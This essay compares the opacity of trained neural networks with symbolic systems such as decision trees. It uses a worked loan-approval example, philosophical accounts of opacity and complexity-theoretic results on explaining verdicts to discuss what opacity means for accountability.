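# The Opacity of Deep Learning Compared with Symbolic AI, and What It Means for Accountability

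## Background: decision trees, neural networks and accountability

Opacity, in artificial intelligence, is the difficulty of finding out why a computer system produced a particular output. Most discussion of it contrasts two ways of building such systems. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes symbolic AI, which dominated the field's early decades, as the manipulation of explicit symbols by hand-crafted rules. The symbols stand for things people can name, such as income or debt, and a program applies the rules. In deep learning, which underlies today's chatbots and image recognisers, engineers collect examples that represent the problem and fit a mathematical model to them instead of writing rules. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022) that the training process sets the model's many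 parameters.

Governments and companies now use automated systems, many of them built with machine learning, to make decisions about credit, welfare, housing, jobs and immigration. Someone who is denied a loan or a job, for example, may want to know how the decision was made, whether it was right, and who is accountable for it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

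### One loan decision, two models

Suppose a bank reduces every loan applicant to three yes/no facts: steady income (x1), low debt (x2) and no missed payments (x3). A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0.

A decision tree is a model that reaches a decision through a sequence of questions, with each answer determining the next question. The bank's tree starts with income, and an applicant without a steady income is refused. If the income is steady, the next question is about debt, and an applicant with low debt is approved. An applicant with high debt is approved if their payment record is clean and refused otherwise. Each path through the tree is also a rule in ordinary words, and the whole tree can be summarised in one sentence: the applicant needs a steady income and either low debt or a clean payment record.

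A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by connection strengths, or weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum on, in this example after replacing any negative sum with zero. Engineers call the units between input and output hidden units. The bank's network has two:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 1)

h2 = max(0, x2 + x3 − x1)

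The verdict is approval when h1 − h2 − 0.5 is at least 0.

One applicant has a steady income, high debt and no missed payments. In the tree, the answers are yes, no, yes, and the path ends in approval. In the network, h1 is 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, and h2 is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The final score is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the result is again approval. A second applicant has low debt and no missed payments but no steady income. The tree's first question leads to refusal. In the network, h1 is 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and h2 is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The final score is 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the result is again refusal. The two models also give the same result for each of the other six possible combinations of answers.

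| Steady income (x1) | Low debt (x2) | No missed payments (x3) | h1 | h2 | Score | Verdict of both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
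| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | approve |

Neither hidden unit corresponds to a criterion a loan officer would recognise. The value of h1 is the number of favourable facts beyond the first, whichever facts they are, and it is 1 for both of the applicants above, although only one gets the loan. More oddly, h2 is 1 both for an applicant whose only merit is low debt and for one with all three facts in their favour, and because the formula subtracts h2, it counts against both of them. The requirement of a steady income is at the top of the tree, but it has no unit of its own in the network and results from how the values of h1 and h2 offset each other.

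This hardly matters with three yes/no facts, since anyone can list the eight possible applicants in a table and read the rule from it, but with thirty facts the table would have more than a billion rows.

The small network contains eleven numbers: three weights and a constant for each hidden unit, then two weights and a constant for the output. A lender would not choose these numbers by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values, runs past applications through the network and compares each output with the recorded verdict. A method called backpropagation then works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error. The procedure shifts each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the cycle, often millions of times. It adjusts the weights only to make the outputs match the examples. Many other sets of weights would produce the same eight verdicts, and nothing in the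 procedure favours a set whose hidden units correspond to human concepts.

Today's largest networks work on the same principle but have far more parameters. In October 2026, the French company Mistral published the weights of a language model with one trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Several Chinese developers have also released open-weight models of this size, including Moonshot AI with Kimi K3 (Guangming Online, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026). Anyone can download such a model and look at all the numbers in it, but reading them at one per second would take more than thirty thousand years, and the numbers alone would not explain the model's outputs.

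### Three forms of opacity

People call a neural network a black box even when its weights are public. The word "opaque" covers several conditions, of which secrecy is only one. Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in a 2016 article on machine learning, and much of the later literature follows her. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) apply the three to whole decision processes as well as to the models inside them.

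One form of opacity is secrecy. In Australia, an applicant for a rental subsidy asked how an automated system had calculated the amount and got no answer, because the system belonged to an outside supplier and intellectual property law protected it. We can't tell from such a refusal how hard the calculation would have been to follow, since a supplier can keep a decision tree with three questions secret as easily as a neural network.

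Another form of opacity comes from the reader's lack of technical training. Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, a formula that weights facts such as age, yearly income and liabilities and turns the total into a probability. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) classes such models as inherently understandable, but only to a person with some expertise. A statistician can explain what each term does, but most customers can't read the formula.

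Burrell's readers have been most troubled by intrinsic opacity, which remains even when a competent person has full access to the system. Cobbe and colleagues trace it to a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. The usual example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, whose skill lies in the weights of a neural network. During its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that baffled Sedol and everyone watching. DeepMind's engineers had access to every weight, but according to *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024), no Go champion could look inside the program and see why it had chosen the move.

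These forms of opacity have different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose its model, and an expert can explain the formula to a judge. Abiri, who adopts a similar threefold division from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, concludes that the law already has tools for secrecy and missing expertise, and that only the intrinsic opacity of deep learning is a new problem. In practice the forms occur together, as when a firm conceals a model that nobody could have read anyway. But because secrecy and missing expertise also affect rule-based programs, any general contrast between networks and symbolic systems has to rest on intrinsic opacity alone.

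### Explanation and justification

Both systems refuse the applicant with low debt and a clean record but no steady income. An explanation of the refusal describes what led the system to that output. The tree refused because of the answer to the first question, while the network refused because h1 was 1 and h2 was 2, which put the score below zero.

A justification gives the reasons why a decision is right or permissible, whatever process produced it. The bank might argue that people without a steady income often fail to repay, and that the law allows lenders to take this into account. The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which Górski examines, requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances. The bank can make its argument without referring to the tree's questions or the network's hidden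 units. Because the two models reach the same decision on every applicant, the argument supports either both models' decisions or neither's.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between the reasons that favour an action and the reasons for which someone does it. *Reasons for Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but some ministers may have backed it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The entry uses Othello to add a third kind, reasons that explain an action without being the agent's motive. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. His motive is her supposed infidelity, while the fact that he believes in it explains his act. Explanations of a loan model's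 verdicts are closest to this third kind. Facts about inputs and weights explain the output without being anyone's motive, and the same is true of facts about the decision tree.

A decision can be clearly explained and still have no justification. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it cuts the chances of patients who drive a red sports car by a tenth. People lose trust in the rule because they can see how it works. By contrast, Babic and colleagues note, doctors have good grounds for prescribing paracetamol although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

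The drug example supports opaque lending less than it first appears to. Trials can show that paracetamol works because patients who take it can report whether their pain has gone, but a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

Whether a decision is justified can also depend partly on how it was made. Górski warns that seemingly neutral data can stand in for race or gender in credit scoring. A bank suspected of this cannot clear itself merely by pointing out that the applicant's income was low. It has to show what the model's output depended on. Age is a simpler case. A statement that an applicant's age contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection explains the decision without settling whether a lender may consider age at all, but it gives the applicant something to contest.

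Writers disagree about how closely explanation and justification are related. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as part of justification, so that whoever justifies a decision has also explained it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a looser definition from a survey, in which a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good, whether or not it also describes how the decision was made. The looser definition is better here because the stricter one would settle by definition whether anyone can justify an opaque system's decision.

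### Accountability

Both notions reappear in the most widely cited definition of accountability, which comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complains that the word has become a catch-all for good intentions and defines it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

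Bovens says an actor must face possible consequences to be accountable, because otherwise it is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get results. He also says transparency does not amount to accountability, since openness does not guarantee scrutiny by any particular forum. A bank that posted its decision tree on its website would be transparent, and it would become accountable for a refusal once a court or regulator could summon it, question it about that refusal and impose consequences.

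The actor in this relation is the bank. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) similarly describes a forum that questions a responsible party about the AI, though the paper first blurs the point by complaining that people cannot question or sanction today's AI, as though the software itself were the actor. It compares this arrangement with Magna Carta, under which 25 elected barons could demand redress from the king of England and enforce it with arms. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that neither national nor international law recognises an AI system as a legal subject, so liability has to fall on people and organisations.

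An organisation's account of itself also covers far more than a model. Cobbe and colleagues argue that faults often originate in the purpose a system serves, the assumptions of its designers or the way staff use it. They add a fourth form of opacity to Burrell's three, called unwitting opacity, which occurs when those in charge never thought to keep the relevant records. Replacing the bank's neural network with its decision tree would not create those records.

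### Three claims about opaque systems

Many writers hold some version of a view that combines these ideas. It consists of three claims, which need separate testing because different kinds of evidence bear on them.

The first is that neural networks are opaque in a way that symbolic systems are not. Abiri argues for this by comparing AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, and describes Deep Blue as a classic expert system, a program that applies a specialist's if-then rules. According to Abiri, a grandmaster could trace the logic of any of Deep Blue's moves step by step. The example is poor because Deep Blue owed its strength largely to searching some 200 million positions a second, and no grandmaster could follow a trace of that length, however legible each step. The contrast between the two small loan models is clearer, but no bank decides loans on only three yes/no facts.

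The second claim is that this opacity undermines accountability. Abiri argues that citizens who cannot learn the reasoning behind a decision cannot contest it or judge whether it was fair. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that where liability depends on fault, victims seeking damages must prove that somebody caused the harm intentionally or negligently, and reconstructing how an AI system got from input to output may be slow, expensive or impossible. In Bovens's terms, opacity plainly threatens the actor's ability to explain its conduct. It is less obvious that opacity also prevents the actor from justifying that conduct, or the forum from asking questions and imposing consequences.

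The third claim is that, historically, opaque systems prevailed in the research programme that began with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine by text and has to say which is the person. The game tests only outward behaviour. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) states its result in its title, and *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) presents today's trained networks as vindicating Turing's hope for machines that learn from experience. If these papers are right, opaque systems met the field's most famous standard, which did not assess whether people could understand how they worked.

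## What makes a trained network opaque: the philosophical analysis

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, denied that computer programs are black boxes, because "we can open them up and look inside". Sudmann quotes this remark at the start of an essay on deep learning, *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*. It is literally true of neural networks too, since anyone with the weights can calculate every intermediate value for any input, as with the loan network above. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, allows that in a sense such networks "are not opaque at all", because every step of their arithmetic is explicit and someone could print it out.

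Fleisher (2022) writes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that the programmers of a deep network know how its units work, how they connect and which algorithm set the weights, yet in some sense don't know why the system does what it does. Some philosophers think this is because the network contains more detail than anyone can take in. Others think that even a reader with unlimited patience would lack a description in terms a person can use. The difference matters for the comparison with symbolic AI, because rule-based programs can also grow very large.

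### Humphreys's definition

Much of this literature starts from a definition written for computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The loan network is opaque in this sense to a clerk until the clerk has studied its weights. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to human beings, because their computations are too fast and complex for any individual or group to reproduce or understand.

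Speed contributes little to a computation's opacity. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, observes that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. The obstacle is length, since checking a long computation by hand might take more than a lifetime. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, includes this limit in his definition of a simulatable model, one whose calculations a person can step through in reasonable time to reach a prediction. Creel replies that tracing one prediction is not enough to make a whole system transparent, since even a very tangled program may have one easy path, such as one straight to an error message.

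Humphreys's definition also leaves open which elements are relevant. If they are the weights, a large network is opaque because it has too many for anyone to know. But if the relevant element is the rule that the weights jointly carry out, someone could know every weight and still not know the rule. For example, a reader could memorise the loan network's eleven numbers and not notice that it never approves anyone who lacks a steady income.

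*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) takes a narrower definition from Durán and Formanek, under which a process is opaque to people who cannot survey all the steps of the justification. This fits the concern with accountability, but it blurs the line between explaining a decision and justifying it. The bank's argument that people without a steady income often fail to repay includes none of the network's calculations. Under this definition, a banker who knew that argument but had never seen the network's weights might count as having a transparent system.

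### Training and the trained model

Engineers understand how to train a neural network better than they understand anything else about it. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that students in a first machine learning course often write their own version of backpropagation, and that well-maintained public code exists for training many kinds of network. They find nothing mysterious in the procedure, but the trained model is opaque because nobody can generally work out the rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Creel likewise distinguishes the algorithm that guides learning from the one that learning produces.

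Someone can understand how a network is trained and still not know how a particular weight got its value. A network with a single unit is enough to show this. The unit receives three facts about each of the bank's applicants: whether they have a steady income, low debt and no missed payments. Its three weights start at 0, and it approves an applicant when the weighted sum is above 0. If it wrongly refuses an applicant, the training rule adds 1 to the weight of each fact in the applicant's favour. If it wrongly approves one, the rule subtracts 1 from each of those weights. The bank has three past cases. It approved Ana, who had a steady income and low debt, and Ben, who had a steady income and no missed payments. It refused Carl, who had none of the three.

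If training begins with Ana, the unit gives her a score of 0 and wrongly refuses her, so the weights become 1, 1 and 0. It then gets Ben and Carl right, so the weights don't change again. If training begins with Ben, the weights end up as 1, 0 and 1. Both versions fit all three cases, but the version that started with Ana would approve a new applicant whose only merit is low debt, and the other would refuse.

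Both versions are easy to read. The one trained on Ana's case first approves everyone who has a steady income or low debt. But unless somebody recorded the order of the cases, nobody can tell from the weights and the data why low debt counts and a clean payment record does not.

Søgaard calls a model training-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, how its parameters came from its training data, and inference-opaque when they cannot say, on inspection, why in general it produces a given output from a given input. The single unit is training-opaque but not inference-opaque. Søgaard's account is compatible with Duede and Davey's claim that training is transparent, because their claim is about the training procedure, whereas Søgaard's term is about the history of a particular set of weights.

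### Søgaard's five properties

Søgaard asks which properties of deep networks are sufficient to make a model opaque. He examines five that other writers have blamed: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, parameters without a defined meaning, and incremental training. He tests each property by adding it to a small transparent model and considering whether the model becomes opaque. The models he uses are small decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, which use probabilities to weigh the evidence from each fact separately. Removing a property from a deep network would be a poor test, because another source of opacity might remain.

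Size alone can make a model inference-opaque. No one could follow a decision tree with millions of nested questions, or a naive Bayes model with millions of probabilities, even though each fact in the latter contributes separately. A person can grasp that eight positive words in a film review outweighed four negative ones, but nobody can keep thousands of such words in mind. Size does not produce training-opacity, however, because each probability in even a huge naive Bayes model is a simple statistic that anyone can recompute from the data.

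Søgaard argues that the next two properties, continuous values and nonlinearity, cause neither kind of opacity. Naive Bayes also works with continuous values, and a rule about people above a certain height and age is easy to follow. Decision trees are also nonlinear. The most common nonlinear function in networks stays flat up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, which he compares to a simple tax system.

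Søgaard also concludes that hidden units' lack of defined meaning does not make a network opaque, although it seems a more likely cause because it is the most obvious difference between hidden units and the questions in a decision tree. He compares a hidden unit to a compound variable such as "mass", which physicists use as shorthand for volume times density. A small tree with a question about mass would still be readable.

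Incremental training, in which the weights change after each small batch of examples, has no effect on inference-opacity. A random draw could, by an enormous coincidence, produce exactly the same weights as a long training run, and the two networks would be equally hard to read. But incremental training is sufficient for training-opacity, as the example of Ana and Ben suggests, unless the method guarantees the same result regardless of the order of the examples. ID5R, an algorithm for learning decision trees, has such a guarantee.

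Søgaard concludes that inference-opacity comes from size and training-opacity from incremental training, and that neither is unique to neural networks. He also hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits that he cannot prove that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

The loan network is a fair test of the hypothesis because it is small and nonlinear, and its hidden units don't represent anything a loan officer would recognise. Let *s* be the number of yes answers (0, 1 or 2) to the questions about low debt and no missed payments.

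With a steady income: h1 − h2 = s − max(0, s − 1), which is 0 if s = 0 and 1 otherwise.

Without a steady income: h1 − h2 = max(0, s − 1) − s, which is 0 if s = 0 and −1 otherwise.

The network approves an applicant when the difference is at least 0.5, which happens only when the applicant has a steady income and at least one of the other two merits. Two lines of algebra were enough to find this rule, which is the same as the tree's, so the example does not refute Søgaard's hypothesis.

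The algebra, however, did not give h1 or h2 a meaning. It divided applicants into cases and stated the result in terms of the bank's own three facts. Each hidden unit is either at zero or above it, so two units allow at most four combinations. Thirty units allow up to 2³⁰, more than a billion, which makes this method impractical. Readers of the tree don't need it, because every question is already in the bank's terms. Undefined parameters therefore do little to hinder understanding of a small model but may greatly hinder understanding of a large one, and a test that adds one property at a time to small models cannot detect this.

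Søgaard considers the objection that the five properties cause opacity in combination. He answers that several other learning methods also combine size, undefined parameters and incremental training. One of them is the online random forest, a collection of trees that the method updates as data arrive, and he calls small forests of this kind clearly transparent. But this example is again a small model, and the parameters' lack of meaning never mattered much in small models. The comparison with mass has a similar weakness. Mass appears in many other calculations, and a physicist can measure it with a balance, whereas h1 has no use outside the bank's formula.

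### How other schemes divide the problem

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by level of description. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. In the loan network, the functional level is the rule about income, debt and payments, and the structural level is the way h1 and h2 offset each other to produce that rule.

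A system can have any of these without the others. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data, and studying the program would not reveal this. Creel also puts some unfair decisions at this level. Courts have used scores that predict reoffending partly from earlier arrests. If the police arrest members of one racial group more readily for the same conduct, the scores will carry that bias, and a defendant could not discover it from the algorithm or the code without knowing how the data were produced.

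Creel thinks that someone with the weights could trace the response of every unit in a smaller network, and so would know in one sense how the code works. That person would still lack functional transparency, because they would not know how much each unit contributed or why the network classified the case correctly. Duede and Davey apply Creel's levels of transparency more strictly, holding that people who do not know which algorithm a trained network follows cannot know how its code realises that algorithm either.

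The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes how-opacity from what-opacity, terms that Søgaard relates loosely to his own. How-opacity concerns the way training changes the function a network computes, and what-opacity concerns which features of the data the network has learned to rely on. Boge's main example comes from particle physics. Researchers trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that contained a particle of interest. It did well with low-level measurements, such as the momentum of particle tracks, and improved only a little when it also received quantities that physicists derive from them, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to extract the information in the derived quantities by itself. They could recognise this information because physicists already had concepts for it. In a search for unknown phenomena,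 physicists might have no concept for what the network had learned.

Boge holds that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Søgaard objects that people also find other kinds of learned model inference-opaque, so if Boge is right, what-opacity must be narrower than inference-opacity. The physics example suggests that what-opacity might occur when a person can follow a calculation but finds that it depends on something that has no name, which is different from being unable to follow a calculation because it is long. Fleisher makes the related point that even if researchers learned which features of the world a network tracks, those features would probably be so complex that they looked arbitrary, and he applies this to networks in general.

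Müller treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. Under shallow opacity, a customer does not know how a bank's system reached its verdict, although the bank could find out. Under standard opacity, the experts cannot find out either, and Müller considers this specific to machine learning. Deep opacity, which is unrelated to the depth of a network, concerns what people might learn from a body of data by using future methods or combining it with other data. For example, nobody can guarantee that an anonymous database will stay anonymous, because a later analyst may find a way to identify the people in it. This is a serious problem for privacy, but it would arise even if the bank used only its three-question tree.

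| Question | Søgaard | Creel | Boge | Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the trained model give these outputs? | inference-opacity | lack of functional transparency | what-opacity, in part | standard opacity |
| How did these examples lead to these weights? | training-opacity | no separate term | how-opacity | no separate term |
| How does the code carry out the algorithm? | not covered | lack of structural transparency | not covered | not covered |
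| What happened in this run, with this machine and data? | not covered | lack of run transparency | not covered | not covered |
| Is the institution withholding an explanation it could give? | not covered | set aside | not covered | shallow opacity |
| What might the data reveal later? | not covered | not covered | not covered | deep opacity |

The schemes agree most closely on the question in the top row, the one a refused applicant is most likely to ask. They disagree about whether neural networks have a distinctive kind of opacity. Boge and Müller each describe one form that only learned models have. Søgaard denies that any form is unique to neural networks, and Creel finds a lack of functional transparency in programs that people wrote by hand.

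### A difference of degree or of kind

If opacity depends on the observer and grows with a system's size, neural networks and symbolic systems may differ in opacity only in degree. Both premises of this objection have some support.

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif notes that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of AI systems and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with them. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time. He accepts that new mathematics could one day replace a simulation with equations that people can solve, which would remove the opacity. This doesn't make opacity arbitrary, because Burrell's idea of intrinsic opacity assumes a competent observer with full access, and we can compare how opaque a network and a rule-based program are to that observer. Opacity still depends on time, since better methods for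 reading networks could make them less opaque.

Size is the more serious half of the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* describes a spectrum from black box to transparent and quotes a remark that some technically transparent systems are complex enough to count as black boxes in practice. Søgaard adds that programmers can generally translate a network into a decision tree. The loan network becomes a short tree. It refuses any applicant with no more than one fact in their favour. For the rest, it checks whether the yes answers on debt and payments outnumber those on income. If they don't, it approves the applicant. If they do, it approves only an applicant with a steady income.

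This small tree gives the right verdict for all eight applicants. It is readable because its questions involve adding up three familiar facts. Translating a large network in the same way would produce questions about whether some weighted mixture of a thousand inputs exceeds some number, and the tree format would not help anyone understand them. So the bank's original tree is legible because each question is about something a loan officer can name, not because of its branching shape.

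Defenders of a difference in kind can build on this, because a symbol such as "low debt" keeps the meaning people gave it whether the program has three rules or three million, while a hidden unit has no assigned meaning in a network of any size. Duede and Davey offer a good example for this reply, the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977 for which a computer checked 1,834 graphs, which took more than a month. No mathematician can survey the whole computation, but at any moment Appel and Haken could in principle have said which graph the program was considering and how far it had got in looking for a colouring. If a trained network judged the same graphs, an observer might know which graph it was processing but would not generally know how it was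 evaluating that graph.

The example shows that a very long computation can remain intelligible, but not that a very large set of rules can, because Appel and Haken understood the procedure they automated and could have followed it themselves. Climate models are a harder case. They combine separate models of the oceans, ice, clouds and much else, and programmers keep them working with what Creel, following Lenhard and Winsberg, calls kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical reason behind them. Even if every variable in such a program has a name, its programmers may be unable to say what algorithm the whole program carries out.

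A name also does not guarantee that a piece of code does what its readers suppose. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, computed the same model with two standard cosmology packages. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. People had assigned clear meanings to these functions, but the code computed something slightly different.

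The reply therefore holds much better for the parts of a symbolic program than for the whole. Suppose a lender's tree contains a million questions. If it branches evenly, any one applicant's path includes only about twenty of them, which the applicant can read. A regulator who wants to know whether any question concerns age can search for the word. In a network, age may feed into every hidden unit, mixed with everything else, and there is no list of questions to search. But even with the tree, finding every question about age would not tell the regulator how many verdicts depend on age. In a tree of that size, no one could work that out just by reading the questions.

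## How hard it is to compute the reasons for a decision: the mathematical results

A computer might work out how many of a decision tree's verdicts depend on age even when a person cannot do so by reading the tree. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, can be used to compare how hard such questions are to answer for different models. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed that one class of models is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question is provably easier to compute for the first class. Under this definition, mathematicians can prove or refute the common belief that trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, once somebody has chosen the questions.

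### Four questions about a verdict

The models in this work take yes/no facts and return a yes/no verdict, like the bank's tree and network.

The *smallest change* is the fewest facts that would have to differ to reverse the verdict. The applicant with low debt and a clean record but no steady income needs one change. An applicant with none of the three needs two: a steady income and either low debt or a clean record.

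A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the verdict, whatever the other facts are. If a system refuses every applicant without a steady income, then lacking one is a sufficient reason for refusal. All the facts in an application together are always a sufficient reason for its verdict, so researchers look for the smallest sufficient reason.

In a *sufficiency check*, someone proposes a set of facts and asks whether it is a sufficient reason.

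In a partial case, some facts are known and others are open. Each way of filling in the open facts is a completion, and the *approval count* is the number of completions a model approves. If the bank knows only that an applicant has a steady income, there are four completions, and both models approve three of them.

A sufficient reason for a decision may not show how to reverse it. The lack of a steady income was a sufficient reason to refuse the applicant with no merits, but finding a steady job would not reverse the refusal. Someone deciding what to do next needs to know the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

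### How the questions rank

A problem is in the class P if some procedure solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Here the input includes the model, so the number of steps may also grow with the size of the tree or network.

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer, even if finding that evidence is slow. For example, if someone claims that two specific changes to an application would reverse a network's refusal, running the network once on the altered application is enough to check the claim. A problem is in coNP if the evidence for a "no" answer is quick to check. Suppose a bank tells a court that three facts were sufficient for a refusal. One possible application that includes those three facts and would be approved is enough to disprove the claim, but if the claim is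 true, there may be no comparably short proof of it.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains problems that would be in NP if the checker could get instant answers to NP questions. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network's verdict belongs here because, even after the right facts have been guessed, the checker must still confirm that no completion changes the verdict. The class #P, which theorists believe is harder still, covers counting problems, such as how many completions a model approves.

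A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. The comparisons depend on these classes being different, which most of the field assumes. A linear model adds up weighted facts and compares the total with a threshold. Barceló and colleagues obtained the following results for trees, neural networks and linear models.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
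|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | in P | complete for the second level |
| Sufficiency check | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Approval count | in P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Trees do better than networks in every row. Neither trees nor linear models do better than the other overall. A computer can closely approximate the approval count of a linear model in reasonable time, but this is not possible for networks in general.

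For a tree, one pass from the bottom to the top finds the smallest change. For the applicant with no merits, one change at the question about payments leads to approval. One change is also enough at the question about debt, since the applicant can either lower the debt or keep it and clear the payment record. At the question about income, the "no" branch always ends in refusal, so the applicant must also change that answer, which brings the total to two.

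Barceló and colleagues showed that the same question is hard for networks by turning vertex cover, a problem known to be NP-complete, into a question about a network. Vertex cover is like placing guards in a museum whose corridors meet at junctions. The goal is to post guards at as few junctions as possible while making sure every corridor has a guard on at least one end. If three junctions form a triangle, one guard always leaves a corridor uncovered, and two are enough.

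A network slightly simpler than the one in the original proof can judge the director's plans. Each input states whether a junction has a guard (1) or not (0). For a corridor between junctions *a* and *b*, there is one hidden unit:

h = max(0, 1 − a − b)

Each hidden unit is 1 if both ends of its corridor are unguarded and 0 otherwise. The network approves a plan when the hidden units add up to 0. It refuses the plan with no guards, and the smallest change that would reverse this refusal is to add the smallest set of guards that covers the museum. A fast method for finding the smallest such change for any network would therefore give a fast way to solve vertex cover and every other problem in NP.

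The proof also limits what programmers can gain by translating a network into a decision tree, which Søgaard says they can generally do. If every network could be translated quickly, one could translate the museum network and read the smallest change from the tree. So unless P equals NP, some translations take impractically long, often because the tree is enormous.

Barceló and colleagues also found a difference between shallow and deep networks, using a finer scale of difficulty. Finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given a further unproven assumption and a limit on how many digits the weights can have.

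### Surplus facts in decision trees

The only hard problem for trees in the table is finding the smallest sufficient reason. In practice, people rarely compute it because they take the path through the tree as the explanation. A path is always a sufficient reason, but it may include facts that made no difference to the decision.

The bank's tree has such a path. The applicant with a steady income, high debt and no missed payments reaches approval after three questions, and the path lists all three answers. But the tree approves anyone with a steady income and no missed payments, so those two answers are sufficient. Someone reading the path could wrongly conclude that high debt counted towards the approval, when it only led to another question.

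*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gave a fast way to remove such surplus facts. The procedure takes each fact on the path in turn, lets it have any value, and looks for a route to the opposite verdict that agrees with the facts still in place. If there is no such route, the fact is removed. In the bank's example, letting income vary opens the route to refusal at the first question, so income stays. Letting debt vary opens no route to refusal, because one route needs an unsteady income and the other needs missed payments, so debt is removed. Letting the payment record vary then opens the second route, so the payment record stays.

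Better training cannot always keep unnecessary facts out of a decision tree's paths. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) considers a rule that says yes if at least one of any number of facts is true. Suppose a lender approves everyone who has at least one of thirty merits. The tree has to check the merits, in whatever order, until it finds one the applicant has, so some applicant is approved only on the thirtieth check. That path lists thirty facts, although the last one alone was sufficient. This holds even for the smallest tree that computes the rule correctly.

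Izza and colleagues measured how common surplus facts are by training trees on public datasets with two established programs. One, from the company Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and the researchers limited its trees to six questions per path. On average, 32.1 per cent of its paths contained surplus facts, compared with 46.9 per cent for the older program, ITI. On a lending dataset, the shares were 73 and 69 per cent respectively, and an average of about a quarter of the facts in the affected paths were surplus. Removing the surplus facts took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for one program and 0.29 seconds for the other.

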